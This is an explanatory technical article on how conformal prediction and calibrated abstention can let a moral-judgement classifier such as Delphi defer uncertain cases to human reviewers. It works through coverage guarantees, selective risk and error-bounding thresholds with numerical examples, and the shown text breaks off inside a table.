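# Conformal prediction and calibrated abstention for deferring hard moral cases to people

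## What does it mean for a model to defer a moral case?

A model that defers decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. If it declines to answer without passing the case to anyone in particular, researchers call this abstention. By 1970 engineers were already working out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to answer, and researchers later studied the problem under names such as "classification with a reject option" and "selective prediction".

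Conformal prediction is a newer method with a related use. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, trace it to Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group in the 1990s. A conformal predictor returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability the user picks in advance. The model can act when the set holds a single answer and leave the choice to a person when it holds several.

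Conformal prediction and calibrated abstention seem well suited to moral verdicts, since people can judge the doubtful cases but not millions of routine ones. They are awkward to apply, though, because the "right answer" here is the one other people agree with, and those people may disagree among themselves.

### From a described act to a verdict

A moral classifier takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict. In the simplest version, the verdict is either "acceptable" or "wrong", and the model assigns a probability to each. The two probabilities add up to 1, and the larger one is the model's confidence. The model learns from labels, which are human verdicts on many other descriptions. Evaluators score the model by comparing its verdict with a reference label, a human verdict on the same case that is often the majority vote of a few annotators.

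The best-known example is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). They fine-tuned a language model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a compilation of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. About 1.5 million of these came from one earlier dataset of social norms, and the annotators were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Given a description of an act, Delphi outputs one of three classes (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short phrase. It classes "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. Delphi does not show a probability with its verdict, but anyone with the model's weights can recover the probability of each class, because a language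 model computes a probability for every string it could produce.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's verdicts matched those of crowdworkers on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples in its prompt. Critics have questioned whether matching crowdworkers is the right test, but even by that test, about one Delphi verdict in fourteen was wrong. The public demonstration drew more than four million queries. If the same error rate held there, about 290,000 answers were wrong, and users could not tell from the output which ones.

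Getting moral verdicts from a model no longer requires one built for the purpose. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) gives general language models a Norm Bank scenario and instructs them to reply only "It's good", "It's wrong" or "It's acceptable". Another of its prompts forbids replies that begin with "I cannot". These prompts rule out abstention by design, but allowing it may not change much. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered models a coin-flip option in dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney, and they almost never took it. An operator who wants a model to defer probably has to impose a rule from outside the model.

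### Calibration

The obvious rule is to refer cases to people when the model's confidence is low, so it matters whether that confidence is reliable. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a weather service that makes 50 forecasts in a year putting the chance of rain between 70% and 80%. Rain on 38 of those days would be about right, but rain on only 20 would suggest poor calibration. If a moral classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence match the reference label.

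Around twenty of every hundred such verdicts are wrong, and calibration can't show which ones, because the model gave all hundred the same confidence. A model that reported 92.8% confidence on every case, and was right on 92.8% of them, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deferral, since no threshold could separate its errors from its correct verdicts. Deferral also requires the confidence to rank cases, with errors tending to get lower confidence than correct verdicts.

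A model can be worse calibrated than another and still rank cases about as well. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, asked two language models to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Saka measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. The gap was 0.158 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.205 for GPT-5.5. Saka measured ranking by the chance that a random violation case receives a higher probability than a random case without one. This was 0.830 for Claude and 0.851 for GPT-5.5, a difference within the margin of error. The calibration gaps may be somewhat inflated because Saka tested on a sample with equal numbers of both outcomes, while the Court finds a violation in about nine cases out of ten. A model that has learned this base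 rate will predict too many violations on a balanced sample.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Suppose for now that the probabilities are correct. The confidence below which the model should defer then depends on the loss $E$ from a wrong verdict and the loss $R$ from a referral, such as the reviewer's time and the delay. A correct verdict has zero loss. Let $p$ be the model's confidence, the probability that its preferred verdict matches the reference label.

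If the model decides the case, the expected cost is $(1-p)E$. If it refers the case, the cost is $R$. Referral is therefore cheaper whenever $(1-p)E > R$, which rearranges to

$$p < 1 - \frac{R}{E}.$$

This is Chow's rule, the optimal policy that C. K. Chow set out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 90%. If an error is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, and a model with two possible verdicts never defers, because the more likely verdict always has a probability of at least 50%.

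Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. When the threshold rises slightly, the cases newly deferred to a person all have confidence almost exactly at the threshold, so their error rate is known. Adding up these small increases gives the error rate of everything the model keeps, without any labelled cases. This works only if the model's probabilities are the true ones, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls knowing those exactly impossible in practice.

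The rule does not need an exact probability, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when a referral is counted as a fifth as bad as an error, the decision depends only on whether the probability exceeds 80%. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so a model can be badly calibrated far from the threshold and still defer the right cases.

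The same derivation works when some moral errors are worse than others. Suppose that calling a wrong act acceptable is as bad as twenty referrals, and condemning an acceptable act is as bad as five. The model should then say "acceptable" only when the probability of "acceptable" is above 95%, but may say "wrong" when the probability of "wrong" is above 80%. It should refer all other cases to a person.

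The rule leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer gives a wrong verdict with probability $h$, the expected loss from a referral is $R + hE$, and the threshold drops to $1 - h - R/E$. If $E$ is ten times $R$ and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. If the reviewer were reliable on some kinds of case and poor on others, the best threshold would vary from case to case.

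### Three ways to set the rule

A **fixed confidence threshold** applies the 90% from the cost calculation to whatever confidence score the model produces. It takes little compute and is easy to adjust. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared adjustable thresholds with models that developers had trained to abstain on factual questions. Each trained model answered at roughly one fixed rate, and retraining one of them with different rewards for abstention barely changed that rate. Training a model only for accuracy and then adding a threshold gave error rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower on average at the same rate of answering. But a fixed threshold does not guarantee accuracy. If the model is overconfident, verdicts with 90% confidence may match the reference label only 75% of the time, and the operator will not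 know.

With a **threshold calibrated to carry a guarantee**, the operator chooses a result, such as at most 5% of the model's verdicts being wrong, instead of a confidence level. The threshold is then computed from a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training. The model's confidence is used only to rank cases, so it need not be a true probability. A poor score leads to more referrals but does not break the guarantee. Conformal prediction is one way to compute the threshold. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, distinguish two kinds of target. An operator can fix the share of cases the model must decide and minimise its errors on them, or fix the tolerable error rate and have the model decide as many cases as possible.

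The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new cases would not change their joint probability. Bellotti and Zhao note that this assumption is weaker than the usual one of independent draws from one distribution, and that conformal prediction assumes nothing else about the data.

**Learning to defer** trains the referral rule on the human's errors as well as the model's, so it can handle a reviewer who is good at some cases and bad at others. The rule sends a case to the person when they are more likely than the model to get it right, by a large enough margin to justify asking. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that one such rule is equivalent to Chow's rule on a data distribution reweighted to account for the expert. Learning to defer requires records of what particular reviewers decided on cases with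 known reference labels. In moral cases, a reviewer's "error" may be only disagreement with the majority that supplied the label.

None of these approaches necessarily catches an unfamiliar case. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, in which the model abstains because a case looks unlike its training data. A model might give a confident verdict on an act involving technology that no annotator had heard of, and a confidence threshold would not defer that case to a person.

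### Acceptance rate, selective risk and the two senses of "coverage"

Two numbers describe how a deferring model behaves. The acceptance rate is the share of cases it keeps, and the selective risk is the error rate among those kept cases. Let $g(X)$ be 1 if the model keeps case $X$ and 0 if it defers, and let $\ell$ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\, g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}.$$

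If a model answers 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 21 of those 700 wrong, its acceptance rate is 70% and its selective risk is 3%.

A model's acceptance rate and selective risk can each mislead when reported alone. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower selective risk, but the second might do just as well if it answered only its most confident 5%, so a fair comparison uses the same acceptance rate for both.

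In work on selective prediction, "coverage" means the acceptance rate, while in work on conformal prediction it means the probability that the prediction set contains the correct label. A model that always returned the set {acceptable, wrong} would have 100% coverage in the conformal sense, because the set always contains the correct label, and 0% in the selective sense, because the model never decides a case. Saka uses both meanings in one paper, once for the share of cases the system clears by itself and once for the 91.3% of prediction sets that contained the Court's actual finding. It is safer to keep "coverage" for the conformal quantity and call the other "acceptance rate".

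### Where guaranteed deferral has been tried

Most work so far concerns questions with an answer key, or at least an accepted authority. For factual questions, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives finite-sample guarantees on how often the model answers and how often its answers are correct. It reports that 75% of the answers the model gave were correct. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) calibrates a threshold on the gap between a model's score for its top choice and its scores for the alternatives. When the gap is below the threshold, the case goes to a more cautious model or a human expert.

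Some applications come closer to moral judgement because their reference labels are human opinions. Researchers have tried deferral with statistical guarantees on models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better, and on content moderation models that flag abusive comments and pass doubtful ones to moderators.

Legal outcomes are another. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) studied abstention on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and Saka, who works at the legal-AI company JudicialMind, added a conformal layer and error control on the cases the system decides itself. The tuned system was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided, and only 0.5% of all cases were both wrong and unreviewed, which implies that it decided only about one case in six and left the rest to reviewers. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the 1,000 test cases, so a rule that always answered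 "violation" would have been right that often with no referrals. The improvement is real but smaller than 96.8% suggests.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of guaranteed deferral on moral dilemmas. The closest is *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), which used exam questions in subjects including business ethics. At a 90% target, the prediction sets for business ethics held an average of 3.4 of the four options. A model that deferred whenever more than one option remained would have sent at least about four in five of these questions to a person. Current models would do much better on such questions, but exam questions have an official answer, which a dilemma lacks.

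The Norm Bank provides plenty of labelled moral data, but some of the standard collections leave out the cases most relevant to deferral. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which supplied part of Delphi's training labels and excludes ambiguous dilemmas by design. A deferral rule could therefore pass a test on ETHICS that included no cases on which people are seriously split.

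## How does conformal prediction decide which cases to defer?

Conformal prediction builds a deferral rule from a model's probabilities and a set of cases that people have already judged. It uses the probabilities to score how well each possible verdict fits a new case, then drops any verdict that fits much worse than the human verdicts usually fit the judged cases. The remaining verdicts form the prediction set. The model decides the case only if this set contains exactly one verdict, and otherwise defers to people.

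The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, in which the operator trains the model on some labelled cases and uses others to set the threshold. Full conformal prediction instead uses every labelled case for both purposes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that this makes better use of the data but requires retraining the model for every candidate verdict on every new case. Delphi has three classes, so it would need three training runs per query. The split version needs only one trained model, which can be an existing one.

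### From labelled cases to a threshold

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure for labelling images, and it works the same way for moral verdicts.

1. Hold out $n$ labelled cases as the calibration set.
2. Give each of them a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the reference label. If people called an act wrong and the model gave "wrong" a probability of 0.85, the score is 0.15. If the model gave "wrong" only 0.10, the score is 0.90.
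3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $q$. Here $\alpha$ is the miscoverage level, the largest share of cases in which the operator will let the set miss the reference label, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, score every possible verdict as if it were the reference label. Put each verdict with a score of at most $q$ into the prediction set.

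If $k$ is larger than $n$, no such score exists and the set has to include every verdict. With $\alpha = 0.10$, this happens when there are fewer than nine calibration cases.

### Why the guarantee holds

The procedure guarantees marginal coverage, meaning that the prediction set contains the reference label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over all new cases and all calibration sets the operator might have drawn.

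A small example with nine calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.10$ illustrates the argument. The rank $k$ is 9, so the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. The new case's reference label would also have a score, even though nobody yet knows what that label is, which makes ten scores in total. If the ten cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new case therefore has a one in ten chance of scoring above the other nine, so its reference label has a nine in ten chance of being in the set.

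In general, let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the calibration scores, $S_{(k)}$ the $k$-th smallest of them, and $S_{n+1}$ the score of the new case's reference label $Y_{n+1}$. Write $C(X_{n+1})$ for the new case's prediction set. By the definition of the set,

$$Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \iff S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}.$$

If there are no ties, $S_{n+1}$ is at most $S_{(k)}$ exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. Exchangeability makes each of the $n+1$ ranks equally likely, so

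$$\mathbb{P}(S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding $k$ up can lift coverage above the target, but by less than $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise it further.

Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ matters when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the tenth score, which gives coverage of 10/11, or about 91%. Using $n$ would make the threshold the ninth score and reduce coverage to 9/11, or about 82%.

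The proof works for a model of any accuracy, but it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. This can fail if users start asking about different kinds of acts. The proof also requires a score that does not depend on the calibration labels. A model trained on the calibration cases would tend to give their labels unusually high probabilities, so a new case would be more likely than the calibration cases to rank near the top. Testing two models on the calibration set and keeping the better one also voids the guarantee, although the effect may be small.

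### A worked example with two verdicts

Suppose an operator holds out 999 cases, each labeled "acceptable" or "wrong", and sets $\alpha$ at 0.10. The rank is $1000 \times 0.9 = 900$, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.62, the set includes every verdict with a probability of at least 0.38.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so both verdicts enter the set when the probability of "acceptable" is between 0.38 and 0.62. The model defers those cases and decides the rest. This works like a confidence threshold of 62%, but the threshold is set from labelled cases instead of by weighing errors against deferrals. The 90% applies to all cases together, and fewer than 90% of the kept verdicts may be right, because a set with both verdicts always contains the right one and so every miss is a kept case.

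Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, describe the same rule for a single case. A verdict's p-value is the share of the $n+1$ cases, including the new one, whose scores are at least as high as that verdict's. The verdict enters the set if its p-value is above $\alpha$. Suppose "acceptable" has a probability of 0.80, and so a score of 0.20. If 430 calibration scores are at least that high, its p-value is (430 + 1)/1000, or 0.431. "Wrong" has a score of 0.80, and if 40 calibration scores are at least that high, its p-value is (40 + 1)/1000, or 0.041. For any $\alpha$ from 0.041 up to but not including 0.431, the set holds only "acceptable" and the model keeps the case. The set holds both verdicts if $\alpha$ is below 0.041 and is empty if $\alpha$ is 0.431 or higher.

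### Empty sets

Empty sets are common when the model is accurate. Suppose a better model replaces the first one and its 900th smallest score is 0.40. A verdict now needs a probability of at least 0.60, so at most one verdict can qualify. If the more likely verdict has a probability below 0.60, the set is empty, and the operator must send the case to a person as well.

| Probability of "acceptable" | Set when the threshold is 0.62 | Set when the threshold is 0.40 |
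|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 0.61 | both, so defer | acceptable |
| 0.55 | both, so defer | empty, so defer |
| 0.30 | wrong | wrong |

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, prove that a two-verdict model cannot produce both empty sets and sets containing both verdicts. Let $t$ be the probability a verdict needs to enter the set. If some case yields both verdicts, each has probability at least $t$, and since the two probabilities sum to 1, $1 \ge 2t$. If some case yields an empty set, both probabilities are below $t$, so $1 < 2t$, which contradicts the first inequality.

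The number of mistakes the model made on the calibration set determines whether it produces pairs or empty sets. A reference label scores above 0.5 exactly when the model preferred the other verdict. So, ignoring exact 50–50 splits, the 900th score is above 0.5 if the model got at least 100 of the 999 cases wrong, and below 0.5 if it got fewer wrong.

A two-verdict model that matched people as often as Delphi did, 92.8% of the time, would make about 72 mistakes on the 999 reference cases. Always returning its preferred verdict would cover about 927 of the reference labels, but the target requires only 900. Setting the threshold at the 900th score excludes the 27 correct verdicts with the lowest confidence. Those cases get empty sets, as do any cases the model got wrong with equally low confidence.

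Sadinle and colleagues conclude that an operator who sees empty sets may be able to choose a higher coverage level. They also show that, if the model's probabilities are the true ones, including every verdict above a single probability cut-off gives the smallest average set size for a given coverage. This helps explain the empty sets, since an empty set has size zero and so lowers the average more than a singleton does. Lowering the average this way doesn't help an operator who wants clear verdicts.

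One proposed remedy is to fill each empty set with the model's preferred verdict. Another is to cap the probability a verdict needs to enter the set at one half, which has the same effect when there are two verdicts. Both preserve coverage, because adding a verdict to a set can't remove the reference label. But the model would then decide every case, even if the operator wants people to review the doubtful ones. A model that is wrong less often than $\alpha$ can satisfy the coverage guarantee without deferring anything.

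A stricter $\alpha$ is probably better. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold for the same model is the 950th score, which comes from one of its 72 mistakes. The threshold is therefore above 0.5, and the uncertain cases get sets with two labels. The operator should choose $\alpha$ on separate data, because the proof assumes it is fixed before calibration.

If $\alpha$ stays at 0.10 while the model improves, the threshold falls. As it drops from 0.62 towards 0.5, the band of deferred cases shrinks to almost nothing. Below 0.5, the band widens again, so a more accurate model may defer more cases.

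Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a pair as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection, where the case looks unlike the training data. This makes sense for one of the scores they test, the distance from a case to the nearest example with the same label, because an unfamiliar case can be far from the examples of both labels. It makes much less sense when the score is 1 minus the probability. In the table, the case at 0.55 gets a pair under one threshold and an empty set under the other, both times because its probabilities are nearly even. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, an unfamiliar case cannot get a low probability for both verdicts, so an empty set doesn't indicate novelty with this score.

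With three possible verdicts, as in Delphi, the same threshold can produce a pair of verdicts for one case and an empty set for another, and a person should see both cases. If a verdict needs a probability of at least 0.38 to be included, a case with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 produces a pair, while one with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 produces an empty set.

### How coverage varies with the calibration set

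The 90% guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but an operator draws only one. Once the threshold is set, the share of future cases whose prediction sets contain the reference label is fixed and can be above or below 90%. Vladimir Vovk gave the distribution of this share in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), which also relates it to results on tolerance regions from the 1940s.

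The derivation assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution and that no scores tie. Replace each calibration score with the share of all possible cases that score no higher. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the model. Coverage is the share that corresponds to the threshold, so it is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

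$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

With 999 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.10$, the distribution of coverage is Beta(900, 100), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. About 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), the standard deviation is about 0.03, and about 95% of calibration sets give coverage between about 83% and 95%. Halving the spread takes about four times as many labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that around 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes, a tiny fraction of the Norm Bank.

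Even with 999 cases, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage slightly below 90%. For operators who want more assurance, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe running the same procedure with a slightly smaller $\alpha$. Taking roughly the 915th score instead of the 900th would give at least 90% coverage for about 19 calibration sets in 20. This correction requires independent draws, whereas the guarantee of average coverage requires only exchangeability.

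Testing the finished system adds more noise. If the operator calibrates on 999 cases and then measures coverage on another 1,000, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a result of 88% would not be good evidence that anything was wrong.

### What the score can and cannot change

A poor score does not break the guarantee, but it changes which cases the model defers as well as how many.

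Suppose a model picked its probability for "acceptable" uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The threshold would be near 0.90, and about 80% of the prediction sets would contain both verdicts. The model would decide the other 20% of cases at random and get about half of them wrong. Coverage would still be about 90%, with 80% from the two-verdict sets and 10% from correct guesses. Reviewers would receive four in five cases, and those cases would be no harder on average than the ones the model kept.

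The perfectly calibrated model that reports 92.8% confidence on every case does no better. It would almost certainly decide every case at $\alpha = 0.10$ and defer every case at $\alpha = 0.05$.

Correcting overconfidence often doesn't change which cases are deferred. If a correction changes the scores but keeps them in the same order, the threshold moves with them and every prediction set stays the same. With two verdicts, this holds for any correction that pulls both probabilities towards one half without reordering the scores.

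Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed a score to produce more singletons. Their objective penalises both the probability that a set holds more than one label and the average size of the sets, with a weight $\lambda$ on size. For each case, their method finds the best set at a given reward for covering more probability. As the reward rises, labels enter the set in order of probability, and a label's score is the reward at which it enters. The usual calibration step follows, so the coverage guarantee is unchanged.

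When $\lambda$ is very large, the score reduces to 1 minus the label's probability. When $\lambda$ is zero, adding a second label incurs a penalty but adding further labels does not increase it, so each set contains either the top label alone or every label. Wang and colleagues call this version the pure singleton score. They compared the scores at a 95% coverage target on ImageNet photographs, microscope images of kidney cells, and four-option exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The table gives the share of sets with more than one label, with the average set size in brackets.

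| Task | 1 minus probability | Singleton-optimised | Pure singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, older model | 46.6% (2.3) | 37.0% (2.5) | 24.9% (249.5) |
| Photographs, stronger model | 22.4% (1.3) | 17.5% (1.4) | 13.5% (136.2) |
| Kidney cells | 78.8% (2.6) | 63.8% (2.8) | 56.2% (4.9) |
| Exam questions | 67.5% (2.4) | 58.7% (2.5) | 54.4% (2.6) |

Empty sets were very rare in these tests, so the percentages are close to the share of cases the model would defer. Wang and colleagues favour the middle column, because the pure singleton score can return sets with hundreds of labels, which is a problem if a reviewer picks from the set. If the reviewer judges each deferred case from scratch, the size of the set doesn't matter, and the pure singleton score lets the model keep the most cases, about 46% of the exam questions compared with 33% for the ordinary score. However, with this score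 every miss falls on a case the model decided.

These gains depend on having at least three labels. With only two verdicts, such as "acceptable" and "wrong", the singleton-optimised score gives the same sets as 1 minus the probability for any $\lambda$ above zero. This is because both scores rank the verdicts identically against the calibration cases, and the sets depend only on that ranking. The pure singleton score differs only when the model is wrong less often than $\alpha$, in which case it adds a verdict to each empty set, so no case is deferred. A model with Delphi's three classes might still benefit from these scores.

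## How often is the model wrong on the cases it keeps?

An operator usually cares more about the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the model keeps, than about coverage. This rate can be far higher than the miscoverage level, so a 90% coverage guarantee does not mean that 90% of the model's verdicts are right.

### From coverage to selective risk

A set with both verdicts never misses the reference label, and an empty set always does. If coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$, the misses therefore add up to

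$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}(\text{empty}) + \mathbb{P}(\text{singleton}) \times \text{selective risk},$$

which rearranges to

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\alpha - \mathbb{P}(\text{empty})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{singleton})}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.10, none of the sets are empty, and 60% of them hold both verdicts. The misses make up 10% of all cases, and they all fall within the 40% that the model keeps, so 25% of its verdicts are wrong. Without empty sets, the selective risk is above $\alpha$ whenever the model defers anything.

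Empty sets have the opposite effect. For the model that was right on 92.8% of 999 calibration cases, 27 correct verdicts were replaced by empty sets at $\alpha = 0.10$. If 13 of its 72 wrong verdicts had equally low confidence, it would have 40 empty sets and 959 singletons, 59 of them wrong. Its selective risk would then be 6.2%, only one percentage point below the 7.2% error rate from deciding every case. Both of these systems have 90% coverage.

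Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the formula for a predictor that breaks ties at random and receives the correct label after every case. They point out that earlier papers had applied it to a fixed calibration set without adjusting for the luck of the draw. Their own adjustment is to run the procedure at a smaller miscoverage level,

$$\tilde\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

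which keeps the true miss rate below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 999 calibration cases and $\delta = 0.10$, an operator who wants at most 10% misses has to run at 6.6%. The paper then puts $\tilde\alpha$ in the numerator of its bound on selective risk, but the derivation only supports $\alpha$. If the model keeps 40% of cases and has no empty sets, the printed bound is about 16.5% and the justified one is 25%.

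The formula can also estimate selective risk without new labels. If $n$ new cases produce $e$ empty sets and $s$ singletons, the estimate is $(n\alpha - e)/s$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, 2,000 new cases, 50 empty sets and 800 singletons, it is $(200-50)/800$, or about 19%. The calculation takes little enough work to repeat every week, but it assumes that coverage still holds on the new cases, so it cannot detect a failure of the guarantee.

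Lowering $\alpha$ may hardly reduce the selective risk, because it also leaves fewer singletons. For the model that guesses at random, half the verdicts are wrong at any $\alpha$ below one half. Two values of $\alpha$ can also give the same deferral rate but different error rates, because a small $\alpha$ defers cases through pairs and a large one through empty sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recommend the smaller value in that case.

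### Coverage among selected cases

The problem arises when coverage is measured only on the singletons, after they have been selected. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, study this problem for any rule that selects cases after seeing the data. They cite a drug-discovery dataset on which more than 30% of the sets containing only "active" were wrong, although the miscoverage level was 1%. They also describe a proposal in medicine under which a doctor steps in when the prediction set is large. In effect, every small set is approved, as it is under the deferral rule for moral verdicts.

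They aim instead for selection-conditional coverage:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid \text{case } n+1 \text{ is selected}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee an error rate on the cases the model keeps, because selection breaks exchangeability. A kept case isn't comparable with the whole calibration set, since the model would have deferred many of the cases in that set. Jin and Ren treat each calibration case in turn as if it were the new one, retain those that the selection rule would also have selected, and compute the threshold from them. The method works for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases.

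The false coverage rate is easy to confuse with the error rate on selected cases. It is the expected share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the true label, counted as zero when nothing is selected. As Jin and Ren note, with one new case it equals the probability that the case is selected and its set misses the true label. In the example above, that probability is 10%, while 25% of the verdicts on selected cases are wrong.

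Selection-conditional coverage is still a guarantee about sets. If 25% of the singletons are wrong, restoring 90% coverage among them means adding the other verdict to at least 15% of them. The model can no longer decide those cases, so it defers them. Even if all of them had been errors, 10 of the remaining 85 verdicts in each hundred would be wrong. That is 11.8%, which is lower than 25% but still above 10%, because deferring the widened sets is a new selection that the guarantee doesn't account for.

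In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) first accept the most confident cases and then compute prediction sets for those alone. They prove that the accepted cases remain exchangeable if the selection rule treats the new case exactly as it treats the calibration cases, which requires recomputing the acceptance threshold for every new case. Another version takes less computation because it sets the acceptance and prediction-set thresholds only once, but it needs wide safety margins. With 1,000 calibration cases, a 10% risk target, 70% acceptance, $\delta = 0.10$ and a hundred candidate values for each threshold, the margins exceed the total error allowed, so this version cannot certify anything.

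This scheme can also accept a case and leave it with several labels. When it accepted 70% of photographs of ten kinds of object, with a 10% risk target, the accepted photographs had about 2.5 labels each on average. Several labels might help a doctor narrow down a diagnosis, but if the only labels are "acceptable" and "wrong", a set containing both doesn't give a verdict.

### Bounding the error rate itself

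Instead of using prediction sets, an operator can fix a tolerable selective risk and look for a confidence threshold that achieves it. Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced this approach for modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their method takes a trained classifier and any score that ranks its answers, and returns a threshold whose selective risk is below the target with a chosen probability.

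The method tries a threshold in the middle of the ranked calibration cases and computes an upper bound on the error rate. It tightens the threshold if the bound exceeds the target, loosens it otherwise, and repeats. With 5,000 calibration cases, this takes 13 steps. Computing more bounds raises the chance that at least one falls below the true error rate, so the method divides the allowed failure probability among the steps.

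On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a network that was right 93.5% of the time. They asked for at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence. The system kept 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of the kept images wrong. The proof of the error guarantee has a gap, because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance although the search picks later thresholds using earlier results from the same data.

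Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, test the thresholds in a fixed order instead. They applied the method to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer, and they count an error when the model disagrees with the human majority. The procedure needs a target error rate $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$:

1. Start with a strict threshold. Count the calibration cases it keeps, $n$, and the disagreements among them, $k$.
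2. Find the largest true error rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements in $n$ cases would still have a probability of at least $\delta$. This is the upper bound.
3. If the bound is at most $\alpha$, move to a slightly more lenient threshold and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose a threshold keeps 300 calibration cases and the model disagrees with people on 18, an observed error rate of 6%. If the true rate were 8.2%, the operator would see 18 or fewer disagreements about one time in ten, so the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 8.2%. The threshold therefore passes a 10% target but fails an 8% one. The bound comes directly from the binomial distribution, so it involves no approximation, but it requires independent draws.

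Testing the thresholds from strict to lenient avoids having to divide $\delta$ among them. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true selective risk is above the target only if the strictest such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. This holds even if the selective risk goes up and down along the list, although an early rise may stop the search too soon.

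With a 10% target and $\delta = 0.10$, a threshold that keeps fewer than 22 calibration cases fails even if the model makes no mistakes on them. Taken literally, Jung and colleagues' formula would never certify any threshold, because it requires every stricter threshold to pass, including those that keep almost no cases. An operator should therefore start testing at a threshold that keeps enough cases. Choosing that starting threshold from the confidence scores, without looking at the labels, leaves the guarantee intact.

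### Small error targets need many labelled cases

If the model makes no mistakes on the $n$ calibration cases it keeps, the operator can certify an error rate of at most $r$ on kept cases with 95% confidence when $(1-r)^n \le 0.05$. Certifying a 1% limit takes 299 kept cases if the model makes no mistakes and 473 if it makes one.

| Target error rate | Kept cases needed with no mistakes | Kept cases needed with one mistake |
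|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
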